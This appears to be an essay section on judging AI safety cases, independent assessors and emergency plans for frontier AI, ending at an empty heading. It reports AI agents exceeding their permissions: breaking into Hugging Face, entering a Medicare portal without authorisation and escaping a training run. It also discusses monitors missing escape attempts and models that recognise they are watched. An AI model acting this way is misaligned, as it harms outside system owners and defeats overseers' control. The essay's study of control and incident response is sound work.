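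Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) built its argument about sabotage from numbered claims. The first concerns what to expect of a model before testing, given how earlier models behaved, what training rewards, and how hard it is to produce a model that is misaligned in a coherent or subtle way. The second concerns Anthropic's own assessment of the model, which found no dangerous, coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. The first claim is useful because it doesn't depend on the model behaving honestly in tests, but it is weaker if the new model differs greatly from earlier ones, or if those turn out to have behaved worse than people thought.

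METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage argument for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also found that several sub-claims were weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't have evidence from public use when it first decides whether to release a model. That evidence also depends on someone noticing the incidents, and Anthropic overlooked its own models' break-ins for months.

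METR was more critical of another part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, but a developer has to fix the argument before using it to justify its safeguards.

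Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The change is to Anthropic's credit because it shows that evidence can lead the company to report a higher risk. But readers can't tell from these labels whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. Risk can also rise without a change of label, as when Anthropic rated it as very low but higher than before, after seeing a model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

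It is also unclear how much effect the new verdict had. Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best existing one, but it did not broadly slow its development work. To judge whether "low" is low enough, a reader would need to know the limit Anthropic compared it with.

The August report also revealed that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Any safety argument from those 11 months that assumed the filters covered all use of the models was wrong, even if the filters did well in tests.

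thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first and has changed his mind, because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. His favourable view depends on the assumption that the company did not silently leave out the worst. An outsider can't check that assumption from the document alone, even when the document is 186 pages long.

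### The Nimrod objection

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when escaped fuel touched a very hot pipe.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the years before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who led an independent review of the loss, reported in 2009 that the document was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who wrote and commissioned it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years, and much of the work became a paperwork exercise to confirm that belief. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, the independent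 adviser, for approving the work without checking it properly.

Critics of safety cases see this as a natural result of the method. People whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to stop once they have enough to fill the document. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, fears that safety cases harm people's reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. The pressure may be stronger at an AI company than it was at BAE Systems, since a new model can earn a lot of money and competitors are only months behind.

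Feakins and colleagues reply that what they call "paper safety" comes from using safety cases badly. In their view, a safety case should begin when engineers start designing a system and continue until the system is retired. Its authors should keep a log of hazards, record what they did about each, and change the design when they find a problem. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not just because test aircraft didn't crash. The Nimrod safety case came decades after engineers had made most of the design decisions, so it mainly described an existing aircraft.

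Feakins and colleagues object that many AI safety cases amount to a claim that the developer tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid this problem because they start during training, when the developer can still change the tasks and rewards that shape the model.

The reply addresses the complaint about timing better than the complaint about motive, because a company that starts early still has an incentive to find good news. It can collect one-sided evidence for years as easily as for weeks. A hazard log does not help much either if nobody has to close the entries, as the Nimrod's open hazards showed.

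A more direct remedy is to pay someone to argue the other side. Clymer and colleagues suggested in an earlier paper that reviewers read a risk case, which is an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But even if the ministry had good reasons not to replace safety cases, it could still benefit from reading risk cases as well. In a milder version of this remedy in OpenAI's guidelines, staff write dissents before a run by imagining that it has gone wrong and explaining why.

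Greenblatt prefers collecting evidence, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. If nobody writes down the reasoning behind that decision, only the people who want to release the model will know it. Haddon-Cave could show where the Nimrod safety case went wrong because it was written down, but nobody examined it thoroughly until after 14 people had died.

### Who reviews, and on what terms

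QinetiQ's failure shows that an independent reviewer adds little if it does not check thoroughly. Reviewers of AI developers, however, often want to check more thoroughly than the company allows.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

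The companies could not veto the public report, and METR considers this a real improvement on earlier arrangements. They could remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved confidential information for publication.

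Letting companies withdraw silently from a review can distort what the public learns, even if every published sentence is true. Suppose reviewers carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20, and half of the companies with a problem withdraw. Readers would see problems in 10 of 90 assessments, or 11% instead of 20%. They could not correct for this because they would not know that anyone had withdrawn.

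METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that this influenced which removals it resisted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the conclusion, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its findings but says the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account. The report's statements are therefore more reliable than any conclusion drawn from what it leaves out.

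In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Reviewers with this access could follow up on something they overheard, or read an engineer's complaint that never reached an official document.

OpenAI announced its first four agreements with assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The tasks and limits differ between assessors.

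| Assessor | Task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
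| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research obtained the most useful protection for readers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told them, the Apollo staff can say so and explain how the refusal limits their conclusions. Readers will at least know that something is missing, which METR's terms in the spring did not guarantee.

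Still, the assessors have far less access than employees do. They cannot read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other, and they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. The visits are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreed visit of six weeks on site and a further visit of about eight weeks intended for early 2027.

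thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and its first assignment covers a single training run instead. He also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. They think the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. They may be biased against their former employer, but they also know better than most outsiders where such things would be.

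OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Companies have legitimate secrets, and reading every message would expose private conversations unrelated to safety. These concerns can justify confidentiality rules for the assessors, but they don't require OpenAI to control whom the assessors talk to. If the next agreements include incident records and interviews that don't need OpenAI's approval, the first phase will look like a cautious start. Anthropic's programme should be judged by the same test.

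### Questions for any safety argument

A reviewer with limited time could begin with these questions:

1. *What observation would show that the top claim is false?* If the developer can't name one, the claim is too vague to review.
2. *Which assumption would reverse the conclusion if it were wrong by a factor of ten?* The developer should have its best evidence there. Often it has a guess.
3. *Which tests did the developer run and leave out of the document?* Ten good results are less impressive if staff ran 40 tests and chose which to report.
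4. *Do the safeguards run everywhere the models do?* The reviewer should ask for operating records from every platform, including those for contractors and employees.
5. *Who argued against the conclusion, and what happened to their objections?* An argument about a new and dangerous technology that met no dissent probably had no serious internal review.
6. *What did the developer change because of this argument?* A safety case that never delayed a run, altered a design or removed a feature may be a description of decisions that the company had already made.
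7. *What could the reviewer not see, and who decided that?* The published review should contain the answer, together with any conclusions that the missing material might change.
8. *What would make the developer withdraw the argument after release?* The answer should name particular events, such as a new universal jailbreak or a harmful action that the monitor missed, and say who must then restrict the model and how quickly.

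## Judging the emergency plan and the response

When a developer names the events that would make it withdraw its safety argument, it has begun an emergency plan. It still has to decide who acts when one of those events happens, what they do and how quickly. The table lists six points a plan needs to cover, with an invented example of a clear rule for each.

| Point | Example of a clear rule | How to check it |
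|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A model contacts an outside computer without permission | Show ten old alerts to several employees separately and see whether they agree on which ones count |
| Who may order a stop | The engineer on call, without asking anyone | Phone that engineer at night and ask what he or she may stop |
| What stops, and how fast | All work by the affected model, within five minutes | Stop a real run without warning and time it |
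| Who hears about it, and when | The owner of any affected system, within 24 hours | Ask for the names and numbers, and call some of them |
| How staff keep the evidence | They copy all logs to a store that neither the model nor its own team can change | Pick a run from three months ago and ask for its full record |
| What permits a restart | Staff have found the cause and tested the repair, and someone outside the team has agreed | Compare the last restart with the conditions the company wrote down beforehand |

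A rule such as "senior staff will respond appropriately to serious incidents" is useless for all six, because nobody could tell whether the company had broken it.

### Triggers that people can recognise

Emergency plans often lack a clear trigger. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, looked at emergencies in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts by itself. It found no clear threshold at which such an incident should set off an emergency response, no consistent approach among companies to escalating a risk, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Two companies could therefore see the same behaviour in their models, and one might alert its chief executive while the other only filed a bug report.

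Capability thresholds don't fill this gap, because a company can argue for weeks about whether a model has reached one. OpenAI needed about four weeks to decide that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, and METR and Anthropic couldn't settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research. After the attack on Hugging Face, experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) thought the models responsible might already have been dangerous enough that OpenAI's own policies required temporary measures. An emergency trigger should instead be an event that even a tired engineer can recognise immediately.

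The trigger should also include attempts that appear to have failed. When OpenAI reviewed its September incident, it found earlier cases in which models had reached outside services. Its monitoring had rated some of them less severely than it should have, and the company had misread some alerts as failed attempts, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. That misreading would have mattered much less if the rule had been to respond to every attempt, including apparent failures.

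A broad trigger produces more false alarms. If a company carries out 1,000 runs a month and its monitor wrongly flags 2% of them, staff will have to handle 20 false alarms. They may start to ignore the alerts, or managers may quietly raise the threshold. Anyone judging the plan should ask how many alerts the company had last month, how many were real, and whether anyone has changed the settings since.

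### What a stop order reaches

OpenAI announced Control Room, a central way to stop its research models, on 9 November 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI a creat un „buton de oprire de urgență” pentru inteligența artificială*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works. Every research job, such as a training run or a test, registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software running the model first checks whether the job still has permission. A person or a monitoring system can withdraw that permission, and the model then produces nothing more for the job.

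This design has two important strengths. The stop works on the model's side, so it doesn't depend on the job responding to a shutdown command. Output also stops if Control Room breaks down, so a technical fault can't leave the models running with no way to stop them. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests.

Control Room stops the model's output, but the rest of the job's code keeps running. Playtech.ro points out that a stop also doesn't undo what a model has already done. If the model has sent out a file or changed a password on someone else's computer, staff have to deal with that separately. OpenAI has installed the system across its research infrastructure, so the models its customers use need other controls.

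For models in public use, the usual control is a rollback, in which the company replaces a model with an earlier version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it could do this worldwide, and that it had done so when an update made its model GPT-4o too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that it could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours. Twelve hours is probably fast enough when a model is flattering people, but very slow when it is helping with a cyberattack.

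No control inside the company can stop a stolen copy of a model, or one whose weights are public. Somani and colleagues add that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. In these cases, the plan has to rely on people outside the company, such as cloud providers who can cut off computing power and the owners of systems the model might attack. Someone judging the plan can find such gaps by asking the company to list every place the model runs or could run, and the control that would stop it in each.

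### Records and restarts

Staff can discover some incidents only by reviewing records. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent opened public files and some private ones. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, when it reviewed its models' past activity. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might never have discovered the incident.

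Even two months of records would not always be enough. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in which its models had misbehaved, the earliest from the previous October. To find such cases, a company has to keep detailed records for at least a year. The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies to keep their documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, but that helps only with incidents they have already noticed.

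A plan also needs conditions for starting again, because the pressure to resume grows with every day that expensive computers stand idle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives useful examples of such conditions. The company suspended internal access to a model built for very long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training, began to monitor whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

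After the September incident, OpenAI set a stricter condition. According to Mediafax, it decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run with more tests and safeguards. It also added two independent barriers, either of which should prevent the same kind of incident on its own.

Both responses were sensible, but the company chose the conditions after it knew what had gone wrong and what it could repair. Conditions set in advance are harder to change to suit a release date. The plan can't list every repair, because nobody knows yet what the fault will be, but it can require that staff reproduce the fault, show that the repair stops it, and get approval from someone who would not benefit from an early restart.

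### How long the real responses took

The time it takes to control an incident has four parts:

*time to control = detection + review + decision + stop*

A company can greatly improve one part of its response without saving much time overall. In the two early-summer incidents, nearly all the delay was in detection.

| Incident | Event | OpenAI discovers it | The owner learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
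| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September, when OpenAI told the Australian government |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack itself |

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the access to the Medicare portal and another 30 to tell the Australian government. Australian authorities said that the agent had not reached any individual's personal data and that the portal does not handle medical records or payments. The damage was therefore small, but OpenAI could not have known that before it discovered the access.

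In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days earlier. If the victim had been a hospital or a small business without a security team, the attack might have gone on much longer. The delay was avoidable, since OpenAI's new monitoring, when tested in a later replay, raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point of the break-in.

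Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it published its preliminary findings to help others defend themselves, and Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked the company for working with him, according to Common Dreams. That cooperation deserves some credit, but it can't make up for the week in which OpenAI did not know what its models had done.

By September, detection was far better. It is tempting to take the times from the incident of 20 September, about 15 minutes to an alert and three more to human review, and add the 35-second stop that OpenAI announced in November:

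*15 minutes + 3 minutes + 35 seconds = 18 minutes 35 seconds*

The September run lasted about two and a half hours, roughly eight times as long. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that it did not stop automatically, as OpenAI's staff had expected it to, and that someone eventually stopped it by hand. OpenAI said this led "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". That confusion took up most of the time, and the sum does not include it.

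It is a best case for two other reasons. It combines parts from different occasions, since OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks after the incident. The 35 seconds also exclude the time people take to give the order, because they start when Control Room receives it.

The 15-minute figure comes from an incident that the monitor caught, and counting only such incidents can make a monitor look very fast. Suppose it catches eight incidents out of ten within 15 minutes, and staff discover the other two after 50 days. The average time to detection is then about ten days. A developer that advertises a detection time should also publish how many incidents it found by means other than the monitor.

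Control Room could reduce the delay in a case like September's if OpenAI let the monitor order the stop without waiting for a person. The run would then end about 16 minutes after the model got out. Employees would still have to decide whether to restart it, but the model would not be running in the meantime. If OpenAI leaves the order to people, the plan needs a rule for when they can't agree. The safest is that the run stops unless a named person records a reason to continue.

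A sixteen-minute response would have been fast enough in July, when the models took more than a day to get from their test environment into Hugging Face, but it would be too slow for a model that could send a dangerous file to thousands of people in its first minute. Evaluators should compare the response time with the fastest serious harm on the developer's own list of risks, and treat any harm that could happen sooner than the response as not covered by the emergency plan.

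### Telling the people who can act

Developers and lawmakers often treat reporting an emergency as if it were the same as handling one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities:

- *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange about dangers, before anything in particular has gone wrong. A company might tell its competitors about a new jailbreak, for example.
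- *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition.
- *Incident response* is the work of containing the incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

The Forum, an industry group, runs an arrangement of the first kind. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports that this has improved their safeguards, and it may have, but it would not help an outside victim whose system a model had just entered.

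The Forum also warns that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. A company could meet its deadline by telling a government office within a day that its model is attacking a power grid, but the report would not help stop the attack if nobody in the office knew whom to call. Judging emergency preparedness therefore requires looking at the authority that receives the report as well as the developer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how China has placed AI in its national emergency system. Official guidelines for AI services, issued in September 2025, sort incidents into four levels of severity and cover prevention, early warning, response and recovery. However, Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, and are less developed for catastrophes.

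The main legal deadlines, and the ones OpenAI set itself in September 2026, are as follows.

| Source | Deadline | Kind of incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Safety incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches |
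| EU Code of Practice | Up to 15 days | Other serious incidents, depending on severity |
| OpenAI's own policy | 6 business days | Cases that are ready for disclosure |
| OpenAI's own policy | 12 business days | Cases that need a minor investigation |
| OpenAI's own policy | Longer | Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations |

The laws and the Code concern reports to authorities, while OpenAI's policy concerns disclosure to the public. The owner of an affected system needs to be told first, and privately, because a public announcement might help other attackers before the owner can repair it.

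Legal deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than a careful one. In the Medicare case, a 24-hour deadline would not have started until 11 August, 54 days after the access. To correct for this, a judge should count from the event and treat late discovery as a separate failure.

OpenAI's policy is least strict for cases involving other organisations, which outsiders most need to hear about. These cases generally go on the longest track, for which Fried and Sabin give no number of days. OpenAI says that security and legal obligations can delay publication, and that it may give a first notice before an investigation is complete. Giving affected owners this early notice would be the right practice in every case. A first notice needs only the name of the system, the approximate time and a person to contact. OpenAI could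 have given the Australian government that information within days, unless it needed most of August to work out whose portal its agent had entered.

The Forum worries that companies will file unreliable reports if a deadline forces them to explain an incident before they know its cause. The European Code largely solves this with a series of reports. After the first one, the company sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

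Whether companies should have to report near misses is harder to settle. The Forum argues that laws should define reportable incidents narrowly and leave less serious events to voluntary sharing. It says that a flood of minor reports would hide the important ones, and that companies would share less if everything they mentioned could trigger a legal duty. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they benefit from a narrow definition. Their argument still has some force, because an office that receives 5,000 reports a year will not read them all carefully. But a regulator who hears only about serious harm would miss warnings like the Medicare incident, which did little damage but was an early sign of what happened at Hugging Face a few weeks later. If companies sent in a count of near misses every few months, with a short description of the worst, regulators could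 follow the trend without having too many reports to read.

Employees may also need a way to report a case outside the company. Under OpenAI's policy, any employee can flag a case, and one who is overruled can take it to senior leaders. That is little use if those leaders want to keep the case quiet. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up channels outside the company and protect the employees who use them.

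### What carries over from nuclear power

American nuclear plants have practised for emergencies for decades. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted 16 standards for emergency plans. They cover most of the points in the table at the start of this section, and others such as medical care and advice to the public. The operator of a large reactor sorts emergencies into four classes, using instrument readings and other signs fixed in advance, and must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring one.

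Every two years, the plant and the surrounding authorities hold a large joint exercise without knowing the scenario beforehand. The NRC evaluates the operator, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the authorities outside the plant. If they find a serious weakness, the people responsible have to correct it and may have to demonstrate the correction in another exercise.

AI developers could copy much of this. They could define levels of emergency by observable signs, set a deadline in minutes for the first call, and practise with the people they would have to call. Above all, they could let someone else choose the scenario and grade the result. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent of these graded exercises.

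Other parts of nuclear practice depend on facts about reactors that are not true of AI:

- *A reactor stays in one place.* Detailed planning for direct exposure to radiation covers an area of about ten miles around a plant, so the operator knows which police forces and hospitals to train with. An AI model in California can enter a computer in Australia, and its developer can't hold exercises with every possible victim.
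- *Instruments give a fairly direct reading of a reactor's condition.* Quiet instruments are weaker evidence that all is well with an AI model, which may recognise that it is being watched.
- *Nobody can copy a running reactor.* Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, and although they must go on cooling the fuel, they know where it is. An AI developer may have stopped every copy it knows about and missed one.
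- *Reactors change slowly.* A plant that did well in an exercise two years ago is still much the same plant. An AI developer may have replaced its best model several times since then, and the new one may be able to do things that the old plan did not allow for.

The last difference is a reason for AI developers to practise more often than nuclear operators do. A yearly exercise is a sensible minimum, with an extra one whenever a new model reaches a capability threshold. Public authorities are more important when there is no fixed location, because a national agency can keep a list of hospitals, banks and power companies that no single developer could maintain.

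### What a drill can show

The Future of Life Institute looks for some of the same practices in AI companies. Its indicators include a full emergency drill within the past 12 months and a written plan with a threshold for action, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Z.ai reported that it had all of these. It also said that it had tested its rollback and had arrangements for contacting government agencies about each type of risk.

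Judged by its own answers, Z.ai was one of the best-prepared companies in the survey, but it had not published its plan. OpenAI also gave reassuring answers, describing response leads, on-call staff and thresholds for escalating an incident. Several months later, it failed to notice for days that its models had attacked another company. Its answers may all have been true, because on-call staff can't respond until they receive an alert.

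Public documents also aren't enough to judge an emergency plan, because a company without a public plan may still have an internal one. In August 2026, the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards found that five leading developers had published little about how they would contain a model that resisted human control, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026). OpenAI scored highest, at 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

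A drill tests what happens between the lines of the plan. Suppose the organisers raise a false alert at two on a Sunday morning. It concerns a valuable training run, the evidence is ambiguous, and the incident commander is on a plane. Only the organisers know that it is an exercise. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Step | Limit in the plan | Result of the drill |
|---|---|---|
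| The engineer on call answers | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Someone decides to stop the run | 10 minutes | 55 minutes, because the deputy did not know she was in charge |
| All copies of the model stop | 5 minutes | 2 minutes for eleven copies, 3 hours for one that another team had borrowed |
| Staff save the records | 30 minutes | 20 minutes, but the borrowed copy had kept none |
| Someone reaches the affected company | 24 hours | Not done, because the only contact had left his job |

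The drill revealed three faults that a reviewer would have missed by reading the plan, which included a commander, a deputy, a stop control and a list of contacts. The deputy had never learned her role, the stop control did not cover every copy, and nobody had updated the list. The company can fix all three cheaply before a real emergency.

A successful drill proves much less than a failed one, because a plan that fails half the time still has a 50% chance of passing a single drill. Even if a plan passed ten independent, equally difficult drills in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. At one drill a year, that would take a decade, and by then the company would have different models and staff.

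The company can get better evidence by testing the parts more often. It could call the person on duty at a random hour every week and stop a randomly chosen research run every day. After 300 stops without a failure, it could say with 95% confidence that the stop fails less than about 1% of the time under those conditions. It would still need full drills, because the worst delays often come between steps, as they did in September.

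Drills also have limits. Employees who suspect an exercise may decide faster than they would if a real stop cost the company millions of dollars. A simulated incident also can't show how a capable model would react to an attempt to contain it. And organisers tend to base drills on the last emergency, so a company that drilled only for escapes from testing might be unprepared for the theft of its model weights. Outside graders can reduce these problems by choosing the scenario and keeping it secret until the alert goes out.

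The most revealing document to ask for is the list of faults found in the last drill, with the date each was fixed. If the list is empty, the drill was probably too easy, and the evaluator should ask to see a harder one.

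## Looking for a less harmful option: the last-resort condition

An emergency plan has to let staff stop a model quickly, but stopping it can do harm if hospitals, banks or software companies depend on it. A milder step might be enough. AI developers face a larger version of this choice when they build systems they believe could cause a catastrophe and defend this by saying that every other option would be worse. Philosophers have studied such claims mainly in the ethics of war, because governments often say they had no alternative to fighting.

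### From war to public health

The last-resort condition allows a harmful or dangerous course only if no less harmful option would achieve the same goal. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka (2014) applies it to war, saying that a war is wrong if less destructive means, such as diplomacy, could have achieved its benefits. This can rule out even a war that does far more good than harm. If a war would save 100,000 lives but kill 10,000 people, and negotiations would save the same 100,000 with no loss of life, the government should negotiate.

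Hurka describes a matching condition for conduct during a war, which forbids acts that cause unnecessary harm. Even an army with every right to fight must choose the less destructive of two ways to capture a bridge. Ordinary self-defence has a similar rule. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, lists four conditions that philosophers generally agree on: the defender faces an unjustified threat, there is some reason to put his interests before the attacker's, his force is proportionate to the threat, and the force is necessary to avert it.

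Philosophers disagree about how hard someone has to look for alternatives. Aloyo (2014), in *The Last of Last Resort*, describes the most plausible version of the condition as a duty to exhaust every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of success before using force. In *Arguing About War* (2004), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer objected that a government that took "last" literally would never reach a last resort, because it could always send another diplomatic note or call another meeting. Engineers with a dangerous model face the same problem, since they can always adjust one more filter.

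Aloyo's wording avoids the most pointless delays, because it doesn't require people to try options with no reasonable chance of success. But they would still have to try all the others, and the harm they want to stop may continue while they do.

The usual solution is to compare the options instead of trying them one by one. In *Last Resort and Proportionality*, Shue takes "last resort" to mean the least evil means of resistance. A government can then know that war is its last resort without having tried everything else, if the evidence it has at the time gives it good reason to think that the alternatives would fail or do more harm.

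Lazar's account also covers options that differ in how well they work. A more harmful option must reduce the danger by enough to justify the extra harm. Suppose a woman can stop an attacker by pushing him over, which works 90% of the time, or by shooting him, which works 95% of the time. If he is trying to break her arm, the extra five percentage points don't justify killing him. But if he is trying to kill her and pushing works only 10% of the time, she may shoot him without trying anything else first.

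Public health officials face similar choices when they restrict people's freedom in order to stop a disease. James Childress and colleagues give two relevant conditions in *Public Health Ethics: Mapping the Terrain* (2002). Under their necessity condition, officials should offer tuberculosis patients incentives to complete their treatment before detaining them, and anyone who proposes force has the burden of proof. Under their "least infringement" condition, officials who have shown that they must intrude on someone's freedom or privacy must intrude as little as possible, for instance by giving a patient's name only to people who need it. By the same reasoning, a company that has good reason to shut something down still has to justify how much it shuts down and for how long.

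### Shutting down a model in an emergency

Suppose a company's model is causing $1 million of damage an hour. Shutting it down would end the damage at once but cost customers $3 million. The staff could first try a milder step, such as blocking one function, which works half the time. They would need four hours to judge whether it had worked, and if it hadn't, they would have to shut the model down anyway.

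*expected cost of trying the milder step first = 4 × $1 million + 0.5 × $3 million = $5.5 million*

| Rate of damage | Shut down at once | Try the milder step first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million an hour | $3 million | $5.5 million | Shut down at once |
| $0.1 million an hour | $3 million | $1.9 million | Try the milder step |

Under the literal reading, the staff should try the milder step in both cases, because it has a reasonable chance of working. At the higher rate, that would waste $2.5 million. Comparing the options gives a rule for when the milder step should come first:

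*hourly damage × hours of waiting < chance of success × cost of the shutdown*

In this example, the two sides are equal at $375,000 an hour. A company can work out a figure like this in advance and put it in the emergency plan, so that the engineer on call doesn't have to calculate it during an emergency.

Staff rarely know the rate of damage so exactly. If it is either $100,000 or $1 million an hour, they should shut the model down at once if they think the higher rate is more than about 31% likely. Damage can also grow. If it is $100,000 in the first hour and doubles every hour, waiting four hours costs $1.5 million, and trying the milder step first no longer saves anything.

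The staff may also have an option that is better than both. Suppose the $3 million comes from keeping the model off for 12 hours, at $250,000 an hour, and engineers can test the milder step on an isolated copy. They could turn the model off, test for four hours, and turn it back on if the step works. The expected cost is $1 million for the test plus half of the remaining $2 million, or $2 million. At the higher rate of damage, this is $1 million cheaper than a full shutdown and $3.5 million cheaper than testing the step while the model runs. Reviewers should therefore check whether a plan includes short, reversible stops as well as full shutdowns.

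The least-infringement condition then limits how much a developer may stop. In September 2026, a single run led OpenAI to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A narrower stop would have been enough if only that run had the weakness. But OpenAI could hardly have known on the first day whether other models shared it, so it had good reason to start with a wide stop, provided that it restarted each model once staff had ruled out the same weakness.

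Governments should also meet the last-resort condition. When the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, harmless users lost the model too. If restricting one dangerous function would have removed the danger just as quickly, the order went too far.

Some harms are too large and too permanent for staff to compare options before acting. If a model may be helping someone release a pathogen, they should stop the model first and look for milder steps afterwards.

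### The developers' argument

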